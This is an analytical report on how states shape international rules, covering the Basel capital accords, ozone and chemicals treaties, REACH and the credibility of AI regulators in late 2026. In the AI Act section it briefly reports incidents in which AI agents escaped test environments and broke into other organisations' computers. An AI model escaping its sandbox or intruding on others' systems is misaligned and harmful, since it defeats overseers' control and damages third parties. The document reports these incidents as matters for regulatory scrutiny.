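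Trial calculations by American banks suggested that Basel II would cut a typical participant's minimum capital by about a quarter. In September 2005 US regulators postponed the accord and added limits on how far capital could fall. They adopted a final rule only in December 2007, and no American bank used the new formulas to calculate its official capital ratios until 2014. The EU had enacted the accord for all its banks in 2006. So the United States had persuaded others to adopt a system that its own banks were not using when the financial crisis began.

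Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who joined the Fed's board in 2009, gives the fullest account of these negotiations in *Banking on Basel* (2008). He argues that the Committee built the accord around banks' models before anyone had shown that the models were a sound basis for regulation, and he favoured simpler measures. If he is right, the Fed's success was bad for the United States as a whole. The FDIC had wanted a different rule, so whether "the United States" got its preferred rule depends on which agency's preference is counted. Bach and Newman's definition of influence, which assumes that a state has one preferred rule, doesn't work well here.

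Five large investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, were the main exception to American delay. In response to the EU's rule on group-wide supervision, the Securities and Exchange Commission let them calculate capital under a version of Basel II from 2004.

### Basel III and the 2014 grades

The next round of negotiations aimed to raise capital requirements in response to the 2007–09 financial crisis. The Committee's 2010 agreement raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer. It also added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk weights.

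The leverage ratio is the clearest case of a domestic rule becoming an international one. American regulators had kept an unweighted ratio through both earlier accords, and the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, had called for an international version in 2006. German and French banks, which held many assets with low risk weights, disliked it. The United States prevailed although its banks weren't yet applying Basel II. The crisis was a large part of the reason, however, because banks that had looked safe under risk weights had needed rescue.

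Canada and Switzerland also had leverage rules before 2010. In 2008 Switzerland imposed one on its two largest banks, set at 3% for each banking group as a whole, the figure the Committee later chose. This may be a case of a small state's rule spreading, but American regulators were asking for the same thing, so it is hard to credit the Swiss.

Continental European governments mainly softened and delayed the text. Germany withheld its agreement in July 2010 until the Committee had settled the numbers and the timetable. The final version phased in many requirements until 2019 and let banks count as capital some items that a stricter early draft had excluded, such as limited stakes in other financial companies. France stood to benefit from counting those stakes because its large banks owned insurers. EU members were divided, with Britain wanting tougher rules than Germany or France did, and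 no EU body yet supervised banks directly.

The EU then enacted Basel III with several exceptions. It exempted banks' derivatives contracts with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments from one new capital charge, and it lowered the requirements for loans to small businesses. The Committee sends teams of supervisors from other members to check national rules and gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014 it graded the American rules largely compliant and the EU's materially non-compliant, the lowest grade any member had received by then.

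These reviews can change smaller details of national rules. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the Committee had found 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, 32 of them material, and that members had addressed most of them. The EU kept its main exceptions, and the Committee could only publish its grade.

The bad grade didn't visibly weaken European negotiators in the next round. The Committee had decided to limit how far banks' own models could reduce their required capital, through an "output floor" set as a percentage of what the standard weights would require. American officials wanted a high floor, while France and Germany, whose banks relied more on models, wanted a low one or none. The dispute forced the Committee's oversight body to postpone a meeting planned for January 2017. In December the members agreed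 on 72.5%, to be phased in over several years. For the bank in the example, models might give €28 million of risk-weighted assets, but the floor would raise the figure to €43.5 million, or 72.5% of €60 million. The bank would then need €3.48 million of capital at the 8% minimum, more than under Basel II but less than under Basel I.

### The final package in late 2026

Members agreed on most of this last package in December 2017 and on its rules for market risk, meaning losses from price changes in assets that banks trade, in January 2019. The agreed start date was 1 January 2023, according to a BIS update. By March 2026 about three quarters of the member jurisdictions had put the package into effect or would do so shortly, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The United States, which had pressed for the floor, was not among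 them.

| | Most of the package | New market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, with a final vote at the Fed expected in December | Part of the same proposal, without the output floor |
| European Union | In force since January 2025, with some parts phased in | Due in January 2027, but the Commission has chosen a temporary regime until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Standard method from 1 January 2027, and new rules for banks' own models from 1 January 2028 |

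American regulators have tried three versions. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) puts the increase in capital requirements at 16% for the bank holding companies covered by the 2023 proposal, and at 9% for the largest banks under a revision the Fed outlined in 2024. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2023 proposal to opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Fed's own governors. Michelle Bowman, a governor who had voted against that proposal, took charge of bank supervision at the Fed in 2025. The board approved her version for consultation by six votes to one, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary that favours the cuts. According to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters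 report, she told Congress on 1 December that she expected the final vote by the end of the year.

Michael Barr, who led the 2023 effort, cast the dissenting vote. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr 2026), he counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. Together with planned changes to the Fed's stress tests, he says, the proposals would cut the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8%. Under Basel III's market risk rules, a bank whose models give a very low figure must still hold a set share of the standard amount. The American draft removes this floor and instead caps the requirement at the standard amount. Barr warns that other countries will drop the floor too and start a "race to the bottom".

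Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, calls the departures modest. Some of them accommodate an American law that bars regulators from using external credit ratings, which the Basel text relies on. She points out that the proposal bans banks' own models for credit risk, making it stricter than Basel on the largest part of most banks' business. Both officials can be right about their own examples, and the Committee can't grade the American rules until they are final. Bowman also says she would question American participation in a global body that demanded "blind adherence" from its members.

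Other governments have already reacted. In June 2026 the European Commission postponed its new market-risk rules to see how the United States and Britain would apply theirs, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). The Commission wanted to keep European banks from competing at a disadvantage. The European Parliament and EU governments had until early December to veto the delay. Forvis Mazars' *Basel 3.1* reports that the British regulator also put off the new rules on models, until 2028, and Financial Institutions News (2026) links the Treasury's draft law for the interim to delays elsewhere.

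The American draft may also affect the content of other countries' rules. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the EU intended to start work on new market-risk rules to keep up with the United States. (FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the Committee's market-risk reform.) *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the British regulator was trying to keep pace with the Fed's draft. By November Wilkes was calling the reform under way "US-inspired", in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026), though risk managers expected it to make only a small difference to how many banks used models.

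No American bank was following any of these rules, and no final American rule existed. Foreign regulators were responding to what they expected the United States to do. They had good reason to expect it, because the Fed's board was nearly in agreement, whereas in 2023 it had been split. So credibility did matter in 2026, but the credible plan was for more lenient rules.

### Domestic rules before and after each round

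The three accords contain at least six episodes in which a state or group of states plainly moved a rule towards its preference:

| Episode | Who gained | Position at home beforehand | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% minimum, 1988 | United States and Britain | National ratios that supervisors enforced, and a common American position since 1985 | Stricter |
| Banks' own models, 2004 | The Fed | Divided agencies and no equivalent rule | Looser for many large banks |
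| Leverage ratio, 2010 | United States | An enforced ratio since the 1980s, but Basel II not yet in use | Stricter |
| Definitions and timetable, 2010 | Germany and France | Capable national supervisors, but a divided EU | Looser |
| Output floor, 2017 | France and Germany | EU rules graded materially non-compliant | Looser than the United States wanted |
| Market-risk delays, 2026 | United States | No final rule | Looser in practice, with the Basel text unchanged |

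In both episodes that made the rules stricter, the leading state had already enforced something similar on its own banks. In the other four, the leading state had not done so or had broken the previous accord. The reversion-point theory implies this pattern, which supports the narrower claim that a state needs credible domestic rules to raise an international standard but not to keep it low.

Six episodes can't establish this pattern, particularly when anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. The categories are also debatable. The Fed presented Basel II as more accurate, not looser. The 72.5% floor was stricter than no floor, so 2017 could go in the other group, which would weaken the pattern because France and Germany shaped the floor but didn't want it. Every state in the table also had a large banking market and supervisors who could punish banks. The episodes are therefore weak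 evidence about states that lack both, or about a state with a small market and strict rules.

Neither late enactment nor a bad grade seems to have reduced a state's influence in the next round. The United States hadn't applied Basel II when it won the leverage ratio, and the EU negotiated the floor within three years of its poor grade. The Committee's consensus rule helps explain this, because it prevents the Committee from ignoring a large member. A common minimum that left out American or European banks would also fail at its main purpose. A small member that ignored the accord would probably find its banks less welcome abroad. Barr mentions this concern even for American banks, since foreign regulators want to see that those banks face strong enough standards.

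Failure to enact the rules did weaken them. After the United States held back, the EU and Britain postponed their own versions of a text that all three had accepted. A state can persuade the Committee to adopt strict standards and still lose much of what it gained if a state with a larger market doesn't enact them. The BIS reported that in March 2026 the Committee's oversight body again told members it expected "full and consistent implementation". If the Committee instead rewrites its market-risk text to match the final American rule, the United States will have changed an international standard by declining to enact it.

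## Case history: chemicals, from the ozone treaty to the EU's REACH law

In chemicals regulation, unlike bank capital, the leading power changed. In the 1980s the United States pressed for a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, resisted. By the 2000s the EU was writing the strictest rules and joining the treaties, while the United States stayed outside several of them. Both were very large markets throughout, so market size alone can't explain the reversal.

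### An aerosol ban that nobody had to follow

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer.

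American companies and consumers reacted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could act on a reasonable expectation of harm to the ozone layer, without proof. A year later, federal agencies banned nonessential CFC aerosols. Aerosol use fell by more than 90% as a result, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay published by Central College in Iowa. Jehn (2026) lists Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden as other early regulators and attributes their rules mainly to public concern at home.

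Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and other American companies lost 20% of the global market because of the ban, while British and French companies went on selling CFCs for sprays.

The United States urged the Community to adopt a similar ban, without success. In the early 1980s the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential aerosols, which the United States later supported. The Community proposed a limit on production capacity instead. Each side was proposing the rule it already had, which would have cost it little and the other side a lot. In 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to "appropriate" measures but required no cuts. The United States had by then enforced its ban for seven years, but this credible domestic rule did not give it influence over the text.

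### Why American industry came to want a treaty

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its CFC controls beyond aerosols. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan, which stalled under the Reagan administration. But an environmental group sued the EPA over the delay, and a settlement gave the agency until late 1987 to decide whether to regulate further. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

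In September 1986 the Alliance, which had about 500 member companies, announced that it would accept international controls. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) attributes the change to domestic regulation. American companies expected stricter rules at home whatever happened abroad, and preferred a uniform international rule to one that bound only them. Companies developing substitutes would also gain customers overseas.

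Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's profits. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity. Substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies could make them. No customer would pay that much while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and companies coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

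Historians disagree about whether DuPont already had substitutes. Jehn writes that the big producers changed their minds only after finding some. DeSombre disputes that substitutes were readily available, because DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980 and restarted it only in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe reconcile much of this by reporting that DuPont's chemists had identified candidates by the late 1970s, but that these were too toxic or too expensive to sell. If DeSombre is right about the timing, the prospect of regulation led to the development of substitutes, and a state's rules can change what its own companies want from a negotiation.

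By 1986 industry had come to expect further American rules, which helps explain the change. The existing aerosol ban doesn't explain it alone, because industry had lived with the ban for eight years without asking for a treaty. Expectations about an unfinished American rule similarly moved European bank regulators in 2026.

### The Montreal Protocol

Formal talks began in December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the Community would accept only a cap. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, calls the Community the main opponent of action. He was the chief American negotiator, so he had an interest in how the talks were portrayed. He also reports that the Americans came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Falkner (2005), in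 *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape governments' positions.

The American position was shaky too. In the spring of 1987 some officials tried to reverse it and to have Benedick dismissed, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. By Benedick's account, American industry stayed out of the campaign against the treaty, which would have been much more dangerous if DuPont had joined.

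The European Community faced pressure from abroad and from its own members. Members of the US Congress had introduced bills to cut American CFC use and restrict imports from countries without similar limits, so European exporters might have been worse off if the negotiations failed. Within the Community, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted deeper cuts than Britain and France did, and in July 1987 Britain rotated out of the three-country team that led the Community's negotiations.

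The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999, roughly midway between a cap and a 95% cut. It also barred its members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. By Bach and Newman's definition, the United States had influence, because without American pressure there would probably have been no cut. The Community also had some influence, because the treaty limited production as well as consumption, as the Community had wanted, and let Community members meet the consumption limits jointly.

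Acting first put the United States at a disadvantage, because the protocol measured cuts from 1986 and gave no credit for earlier ones. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an American government laboratory, pointed out that other countries could meet the early limits just by restricting aerosols. The United States had already done that, so it had to make its cuts in refrigeration, foams and other uses where substitutes were harder to find.

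The treaty soon became much stricter. After scientists confirmed in 1988 that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere, the members moved the deadline for ending CFC use in rich countries to 1996. They could act quickly because a two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for everyone without a new round of ratification. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, which tripled the price of many of them. DeSombre notes that the tax made substitutes competitive but also made smuggling profitable.

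### A weak law and three unratified treaties

The EPA had issued its part of the aerosol ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals. DuPont had worked with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the law. TSCA worked badly for almost everything else. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but didn't have to test it first, and about 62,000 existing chemicals could stay on the market without review. The EPA could demand tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. To restrict a chemical, it had to choose the "least burdensome" way to provide adequate protection.

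The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer, showed how demanding that was. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all products containing it. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges found that the agency hadn't properly considered milder measures, and doubted that saving the 148 to 202 lives the agency estimated justified a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The EPA did not use this power against another existing chemical for more than 25 years. In Bach and Newman's terms, it had plenty of expertise but almost no sanctioning authority.

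Meanwhile, governments were negotiating treaties on dangerous chemicals:

| Treaty | What it does | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention, 1989 | Requires an importing country's consent before others ship hazardous waste to it | Signed, not ratified |
| Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | Requires an importing country's consent to trade in listed hazardous chemicals | Signed, not ratified |
| Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things | Signed, not ratified |

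(The Basel Convention has no connection with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision beyond the name of the Swiss city.)

The Stockholm Convention would have required little change from the United States at first, because American regulators had already banned or tightly controlled the twelve original chemicals, including DDT. But the treaty's members could add others, which the EPA had no reliable way of banning, and lawmakers in Congress couldn't agree on how closely the agency should have to follow the members' decisions. According to an article on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, governments tend to support treaties that match their existing domestic rules.

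The United States kept some influence without joining the treaties. It had helped negotiate all three, and the Stockholm Convention lets a country accept later additions one at a time, which suited American negotiators. It also pays into the Global Environment Facility, which finances Stockholm projects in poorer countries. As an observer, it can attend meetings, speak and submit data, but it can't vote or nominate members of the committee that reviews new chemicals.

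A dispute over plastic waste shows how much voting membership matters. In 2019 the members of the Basel Convention extended its consent procedure to most mixed and dirty plastic waste. American delegates argued against the change but had no vote. The change was then due to carry over automatically into a separate OECD agreement on waste, but the United States, an OECD member, objected. The members failed to agree, and each now sets its own controls on non-hazardous plastic waste. The United States had the same domestic laws in both cases, but it could block the change only where it was a member. Weak domestic law mattered indirectly, by making it harder for the United States to ratify the convention and gain a vote.

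### No data, no market

European regulators once had much the same problem as the EPA. About 100,000 substances were on the European market before testing rules for new ones took effect in 1981, and authorities had assessed few of them. The EU responded with the 2006 REACH Regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which made companies responsible for supplying safety evidence.

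Under an article headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, from a few basic tests to long animal studies, and companies that register the same substance must share data. The agency keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. The EU can then require companies to get permission for each use of such a substance, or restrict it, including in imported goods.

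The United States lobbied hard against the law, and many countries criticised it in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, but none brought a formal case. Exporters had good reason to comply. In 2006 the economist Frank Ackerman and colleagues estimated that REACH would cover about $14 billion of American exports a year and cost American companies no more than $14 million a year. If L in the inequality p × L > C is the full value of those exports, complying pays once p, the chance of exclusion, exceeds 0.1%. Lost profits are a better measure of L than lost sales, but even if profits were a tenth of sales, the threshold would be only 1%. On these figures, the EU didn't need to enforce the law very reliably.

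Whether companies apply REACH outside Europe depends on which part of the law is involved. A company can register a solvent in Helsinki and sell it elsewhere without submitting any data in those markets, so it can easily limit registration to Europe.

The list of dangerous substances spreads more easily, because a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers finds it simpler to ask them all the same questions. The IEC has a standard for declaring the materials in electrical products, and its database of substances to declare includes many from the EU's candidate list. Suppliers use this international standard even in countries where REACH has no force.

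### Who copied REACH

Several governments wrote parts of REACH into their own laws:

| Country | Law | What resembles REACH | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Reform of its chemicals law, 2009 | Duties for existing chemicals from one tonne a year | Companies report quantities, and the government assesses the risks |
| China | Rules on new chemicals, 2010 | More data for larger quantities | Chemicals already on the market don't need registration |
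| South Korea | "K-REACH", in force from 2015 | Registration of new and existing chemicals, with joint submission of data | Its own lists and deadlines |
| Turkey | "KKDIK", 2017 | Nearly the whole system | Separate registration with Turkish authorities |
| United Kingdom | UK REACH, 2021 | The EU law as it stood when Britain left the single market | Separate British register and decisions |

These governments had different reasons. Turkey is in a customs union with the EU and has long been a candidate for membership, so it had agreed to align many of its product rules with the EU's. Britain kept a law it had already applied as an EU member. South Korea is a stronger example of voluntary copying, since it had no such obligation and even took the nickname. But its voters also wanted a stricter law after investigators in 2011 linked a wave of deaths from lung disease to disinfectants that families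 had put in their humidifiers.

The best way to separate these causes is to trace how each reform came about. *Assessing Policy Reach* (2010), by the legal scholar Yoshiko Naiki, does this for Japan. REACH influenced the Japanese reform, but Japan borrowed selectively and kept its own approach, in which the government does most of the assessment. Biedenkopf's *EU External Environmental Governance* (2013) studies the United States and China, and distinguishes the EU's promotion of its policies and its cooperation with other governments from treaty negotiations and coercion. That distinction matters because Chinese or American officials might adopt a European method after learning that it works, without any threat to their exports.

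California copied EU law most explicitly, though it copied a directive related to REACH that restricts lead, mercury and other substances in electronics. A 2003 California statute, which cites the directive by number, required state regulators to ban the sale of certain devices if the directive would bar them from the European market.

Congress finally reformed TSCA in June 2016, with support from both parties. The EPA must now review existing chemicals in order of priority and decide whether each new one is safe enough before it goes on sale. It no longer has to find the least burdensome restriction, and it can order tests more easily. In 2024 it used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported. REACH may have helped by showing that such a system was workable and by making American exporters produce the data anyway. State laws probably mattered more, because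 chemical companies faced a growing patchwork of them and wanted a single federal rule, as the CFC producers had wanted a single international one. The new law still doesn't include the central idea of REACH, a basic set of data required for every chemical.

### The revision that the Commission abandoned

The EU has since struggled to strengthen the law that others copied. The Commission announced a revision in 2020 and then repeatedly postponed it. A 2026 Council of the European Union document lists the gaps the revision was meant to close, including poor compliance in companies' registration files and in imports. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's own scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament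 that the Commission would not propose a revision, because companies needed legal certainty.

The Commission plans to simplify the rules through technical committees and to improve checks on imports, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. Chemical companies welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between commissioners and industry, compared with 14 with civil society.

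The EU still uses REACH. It has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and has six more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Roswall said that a proposal to restrict PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals, could still come by the end of 2026. South Korea and Turkey copied a law that the EU itself thought needed repair, which suggests that governments copy workable rules without waiting for perfect enforcement.

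### Hazard labels, built from several systems

The hazard symbols on a bottle of bleach or a drum of solvent come from the Globally Harmonized System, which the UN adopted in December 2002. In the 1990s each major economy classified chemical hazards in its own way, so the same substance could be "toxic" in one country and "harmful" in another. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a common system, experts from governments, industry and trade unions created one by combining the systems of the United States, Canada and the EU with the UN's rules for transporting dangerous goods.

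Its thresholds for swallowed poisons show how the experts compromised. Toxicologists measure these by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a lower figure means a stronger poison:

| Category | EU rule before | US workplace rule before | Global system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | Up to 25 | Up to 50 | Up to 50 |
| Toxic | 25 to 200 | 50 to 500 | 50 to 300 |
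| Harmful | 200 to 2,000 | None | 300 to 2,000 |

The first boundary matches the American rule, the last matches the European one, and the middle one lies between them. The labels are also a mixture. The diamond shape comes from transport signs, the words "Danger" and "Warning" were familiar from American labels, and the standard hazard sentences resemble the EU's old risk phrases. The EU rewrote its labelling law to fit the system in 2008, and the United States did the same for workplaces in 2012.

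No single country exported its rules here, and the strictest threshold was not always adopted, which counts against a simple version of the Brussels effect. The case is weaker evidence against the need for domestic rules, because all three governments whose systems were combined already had working ones. The United States had required hazard labels in factories since the 1980s, and workplace inspectors could fine companies that ignored the requirement, so it came to these talks with an enforceable rule despite the weakness of TSCA. Newman and Posner would expect compromise between powers with similar capacity in a field full of international bodies.

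The balance may be changing. In 2023 the EU added hazard classes of its own, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones, and it has since asked the UN's experts to consider them for the global system. But it is also loosening some of its labelling rules. The European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) reports a deal in June to simplify them.

### Whether the rules or the politics came first

In *Trading Places* (2010), the political scientists Daniel Kelemen and David Vogel attribute the reversal to changes in the strength of domestic environmental groups. When these groups are strong, a government adopts strict rules, and its companies then want foreign competitors to bear the same costs, so environmentalists and industry both support treaties. American environmental groups were strongest in the 1970s and 1980s, and European ones gained ground from the late 1980s. In *Globalizing European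 Union Environmental Policy* (2009), Kelemen also argues that treaties protect the EU's rules from legal challenge at the WTO, since a measure that many countries have endorsed is harder to attack as protectionism.

If they are right, strict rules and leadership abroad tend to occur together because the same domestic politics produces both. That would weaken the claim that a state gains influence by regulating, but the rules would still have some effect, because in their account regulation, or the prospect of it, turns companies from opponents of a treaty into supporters. The Alliance's change of position in 1986 is good evidence that this happens.

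Two cases partly separate the effect of domestic politics from that of domestic rules. Under pressure from its Green movement, West Germany pushed for deeper CFC cuts in 1987, although its own law was no stricter than the rest of the Community's. The United States had rules on all twelve chemicals covered by the Stockholm Convention, and President George W. Bush publicly endorsed the treaty in 2001, but the country never ratified it. Ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate and any new laws needed to carry out the treaty, so a determined minority can block it. Kelemen and Knievel (2015), in *The United States, the European Union, and international environmental law*, describe the American lag in ratifying and implementing environmental treaties as something of a role reversal.

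Kelemen and Vogel explain why governments support treaties, not who shapes them. American politics may explain why the United States wanted an ozone treaty, but not why the Community accepted cuts it had opposed. The threat to European exports, the new science and the split among European governments all help explain that change, and only the threat to exports depended on American law.

The 1991 asbestos ruling comes closest in this history to isolating the effect of domestic rules, because judges weakened American regulation for reasons unrelated to treaty negotiations. American leadership faded afterwards, but in the 1990s the United States also held back from treaties on biodiversity and climate, which the ruling didn't affect. Congress didn't repair the law for 25 years, and ten years after the repair the United States still hasn't ratified any of the three conventions. Politics therefore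 probably explains more of the reversal than the ruling does.

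## How credible the main powers' own AI rules are in late 2026

AI regulators have hardly any enforcement record for foreign governments to judge, whereas the supervisors who negotiated bank capital rules had years of it. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of advanced models only in August 2026, and by early December it had fined none. Outsiders therefore have to judge a regulator by what it could do, which depends on whether its staff understand the models, whether a rival authority could contradict it, and how it could punish a company that broke the rules.

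The table scores seven powers on Bach and Newman's three components, from 0 (none) to 3 (strong), as of early December 2026. It multiplies each power's three scores, as their model does, so the maximum is 27. It covers only the regulation of companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, because international safety standards mainly concern those companies. The scores are judgements made without an index or a panel of coders, and a sensible critic could change most of them by a point.

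| Power | Expertise | Coherence | Sanctioning authority | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2: regulators have tested chatbots before release since 2023, mainly for content | 3: one lead agency and a steady policy since 2017 | 3: can keep a service off the market, and fined Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022 | 18 |
| European Union | 2: the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on safety | 2: one office for models, but national authorities for most uses | 3: fines of up to 3% of turnover and withdrawal of models since August 2026, so far unused | 12 |
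| South Korea | 2: safety institute since 2024 | 3: one statute under one ministry since January 2026 | 1: fines of up to 30 million won, with a grace period | 6 |
| United States | 3: federal testing centre with early access to some models since 2024 | 1: federal government and states in open dispute | 1: state fines only, and a non-binding federal accord | 3 |
| India | 1: safety institute launched in 2025 as a network of universities | 2: one ministry leads, and sector regulators act separately | 1: can block services, but has no duties for model developers | 2 |
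| United Kingdom | 3: testing institute since 2023 | 2: one institute abroad, many regulators at home | 0: no power over model developers | 0 |
| Japan | 2: safety institute since 2024 | 2: a cabinet body coordinates ministries that keep their own powers | 0: the 2025 AI law has no fines | 0 |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. It sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as marking exams, screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbots must identify themselves as machines. Most other systems face no new duties.

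The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, reduce risks such as the model helping people make biological weapons or humans losing control of it, and report serious incidents.

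The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories and doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. No harmonised standard for these models exists yet. Europe's most precise safety rules therefore still depend on the companies' consent, although a company that rejects the code must still meet the Act's general duties another way.

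The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on model providers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The Office can demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then order the provider to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company as large as Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The better-known 7% maximum applies to banned practices.

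The Office is small for this job. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that 34 of its staff worked on compliance in July 2026 and that the Commission wanted 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

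The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

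This would be an awkward first case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. If the Commission lost, developers would learn that the Act doesn't cover a model until it leaves the laboratory, which is too late for some of the worst risks.

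The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but the first fine, €120 million for X, came only in December 2025. At that pace, the first AI fine would come in late 2028. Fining American companies also has political consequences. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July 2026, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price".

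A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. If it puts the chance of the full fine at 1%, the expected cost is €12 million, which may be less than the cost of complying. At 20%, the expected cost is €240 million. The maximum fine is already fixed, so the Commission's early decisions matter mostly for how they change the developer's estimate of that chance.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus damaged the Act or rescued it

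The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
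| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

People who think this damages the Act's credibility point first to a gap in its transitional rules. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to comply unless the provider changes them significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely if it is sold before December 2027 and never changed significantly. A later deadline permanently exempts more products and gives companies a reason to release the riskiest ones early.

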